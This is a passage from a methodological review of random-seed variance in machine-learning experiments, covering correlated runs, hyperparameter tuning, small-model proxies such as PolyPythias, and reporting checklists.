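### Varying many sources of randomness at once

Bouthillier and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of correlation. If k runs share some random choice, such as one set of tuned hyperparameters, their scores are correlated. The variance of their average is

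V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρV,

where V is the variance of one run and ρ the average correlation between runs. The second term approaches ρV as k grows, so extra runs eventually stop helping. In the last row of the table above, V is 389 and ρ is 0.26, which leaves a variance of about 100 however many seeds the researcher trains.

The most reliable method is to tune the hyperparameters separately for every run. Bouthillier and colleagues compared this on five tasks with tuning once and then varying other sources of randomness. Varying only the initial weights, the usual practice, was at most about as reliable as two separately tuned runs, even with 100 seeds. Varying the data split matched between two and ten such runs, and varying everything except the hyperparameters matched between two and 100. This last method took 21 hours for 100 runs, while tuning every run took 1,070 hours, about 51 times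 as long.

The gain depends on the measurement. In a contrasting case for language models, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that a small model's loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the initial weights and data order varied, and 0.0076 when only the weights did. These figures suggest that sharing a data order would remove only about 14% of the variance, though each comes from just five runs. Varying both is still sensible because it takes no extra compute. In a study of bias, the researcher can also resample the training sentences, but should keep the proportions of each type fixed, since changing them could change which rule the data favour.

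Varying all the sources of variation at once gives a better estimate of the average, but it doesn't show which source caused the variation. Identifying that source requires changing one choice at a time, as in a multiverse analysis.

Bouthillier and colleagues also give thresholds for the decision rule mentioned earlier, which uses the probability that a method wins a single comparison. The interval for this probability must lie above 50%, and its upper end must exceed 75%. They calculate that 29 runs of each method are enough to detect a true probability of 75% with error rates of 5%. In their simulations, the rule missed about 30% of meaningful improvements, compared with about 75% for comparisons of single runs.

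The second condition is lenient. If one architecture won 20 of 29 pairs, the interval would run from about 52% to 86% and meet the condition, although the true probability could be well below 75%. The rule also needs adjusting for runs that either succeed or fail, because its formula doesn't count ties as wins. In the earlier example with success rates of 70% and 10%, counting each tie as half a win raises the better architecture's share from 63% to 80%.

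### What small models can stand in for

Researchers rarely have enough compute to pretrain a large language model several times. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) instead studied seed variance in smaller models. It extended Pythia, a family of language models with public data and checkpoints, to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed changed the initial weights and the composition of the training batches.

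Benchmark accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but the models often chose different answers to individual questions. Their agreement settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Two of the ten largest models did much worse than the others after spikes in their training loss. None of the 40 smaller models did. A researcher who had repeated only the smaller sizes would have missed this failure, and even ten runs give only a rough estimate of its frequency (95% interval: 3% to 56%). Van der Wal and colleagues identified the two bad runs from statistics of their weights, using patterns fitted to smaller models, but the method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so it would save little compute.

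Small models can also vary more between seeds than large ones do. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models grew more similar again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. Repeating an experiment at small scale can therefore expose faulty code, unreliable tests and claims that fail even in small models, but it can't establish how much large models would vary.

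In larger models, the variation between runs also depends on what researchers measure, and a stable loss does not guarantee stable benchmark accuracy. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that the loss of a model with 1.5 billion weights had a standard deviation of at most 0.0032 across three samples of training text. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds at 1.3 billion weights, even with the data order fixed.

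One compromise is to run several seeds only for the configuration on which the conclusion most depends. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) does this in a test of whether language models benefit from training first on artificial strings of brackets. Most configurations had one run, but a key one with 3 billion weights had three seeds. Across those seeds, the gain in average benchmark accuracy was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so even its direction was uncertain. Two extra seeds were enough to show that the accuracy gain was much more dependable than the grammar effect.

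Rerunning a model with the same seed is a weaker check than using independent seeds, because it can't show whether another seed would give a different result. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) uses same-seed reruns because independent seeds would have taken too much compute, and correctly describes them as a test of repeatability.

### Checklists and actual practice

The checklist in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* includes a falsifiable hypothesis, a strong baseline, and at least ten seeds per configuration, or 30 for small effects. These are useful minimums, but the baseline should also pass a positive control, and ten seeds may be too few to compare success rates.

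Conference checklists mostly require disclosure. Authors submitting to NeurIPS must state whether they report error bars or similar information, and they can answer "no". *Bidirectional Representations Augmented Autoregressive Biological Sequence Generation* (2025) answers "no" and explains that each main experiment was run only once because of cost. A "yes" doesn't guarantee several seeds, because error bars can reflect other sources of variation, such as the data split.

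Checklists seem to improve reporting. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 responses to a checklist that language-processing conferences introduced in 2020. They found evidence that authors reported summary statistics and hyperparameters more often after its introduction. Papers with more "yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted, which rewards good practice but gives authors a reason to answer "yes" too readily.

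*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) classifies the use of seeds as risky in 48 of 85 language-processing articles that mention random seeds and neural networks. Half of the 48 used a single fixed seed, and the other half varied only the seed when comparing performance. The survey covered only articles that mention seeds, so it can't show how common single runs are overall.

*An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) covers 101 studies in a different field. Twenty-six studies ran their experiments once, which was the most common number of repetitions, and six ran them 100 times. Only 46 used significance tests, and 28 of those corrected for multiple comparisons. Neither survey covers inductive bias experiments separately.
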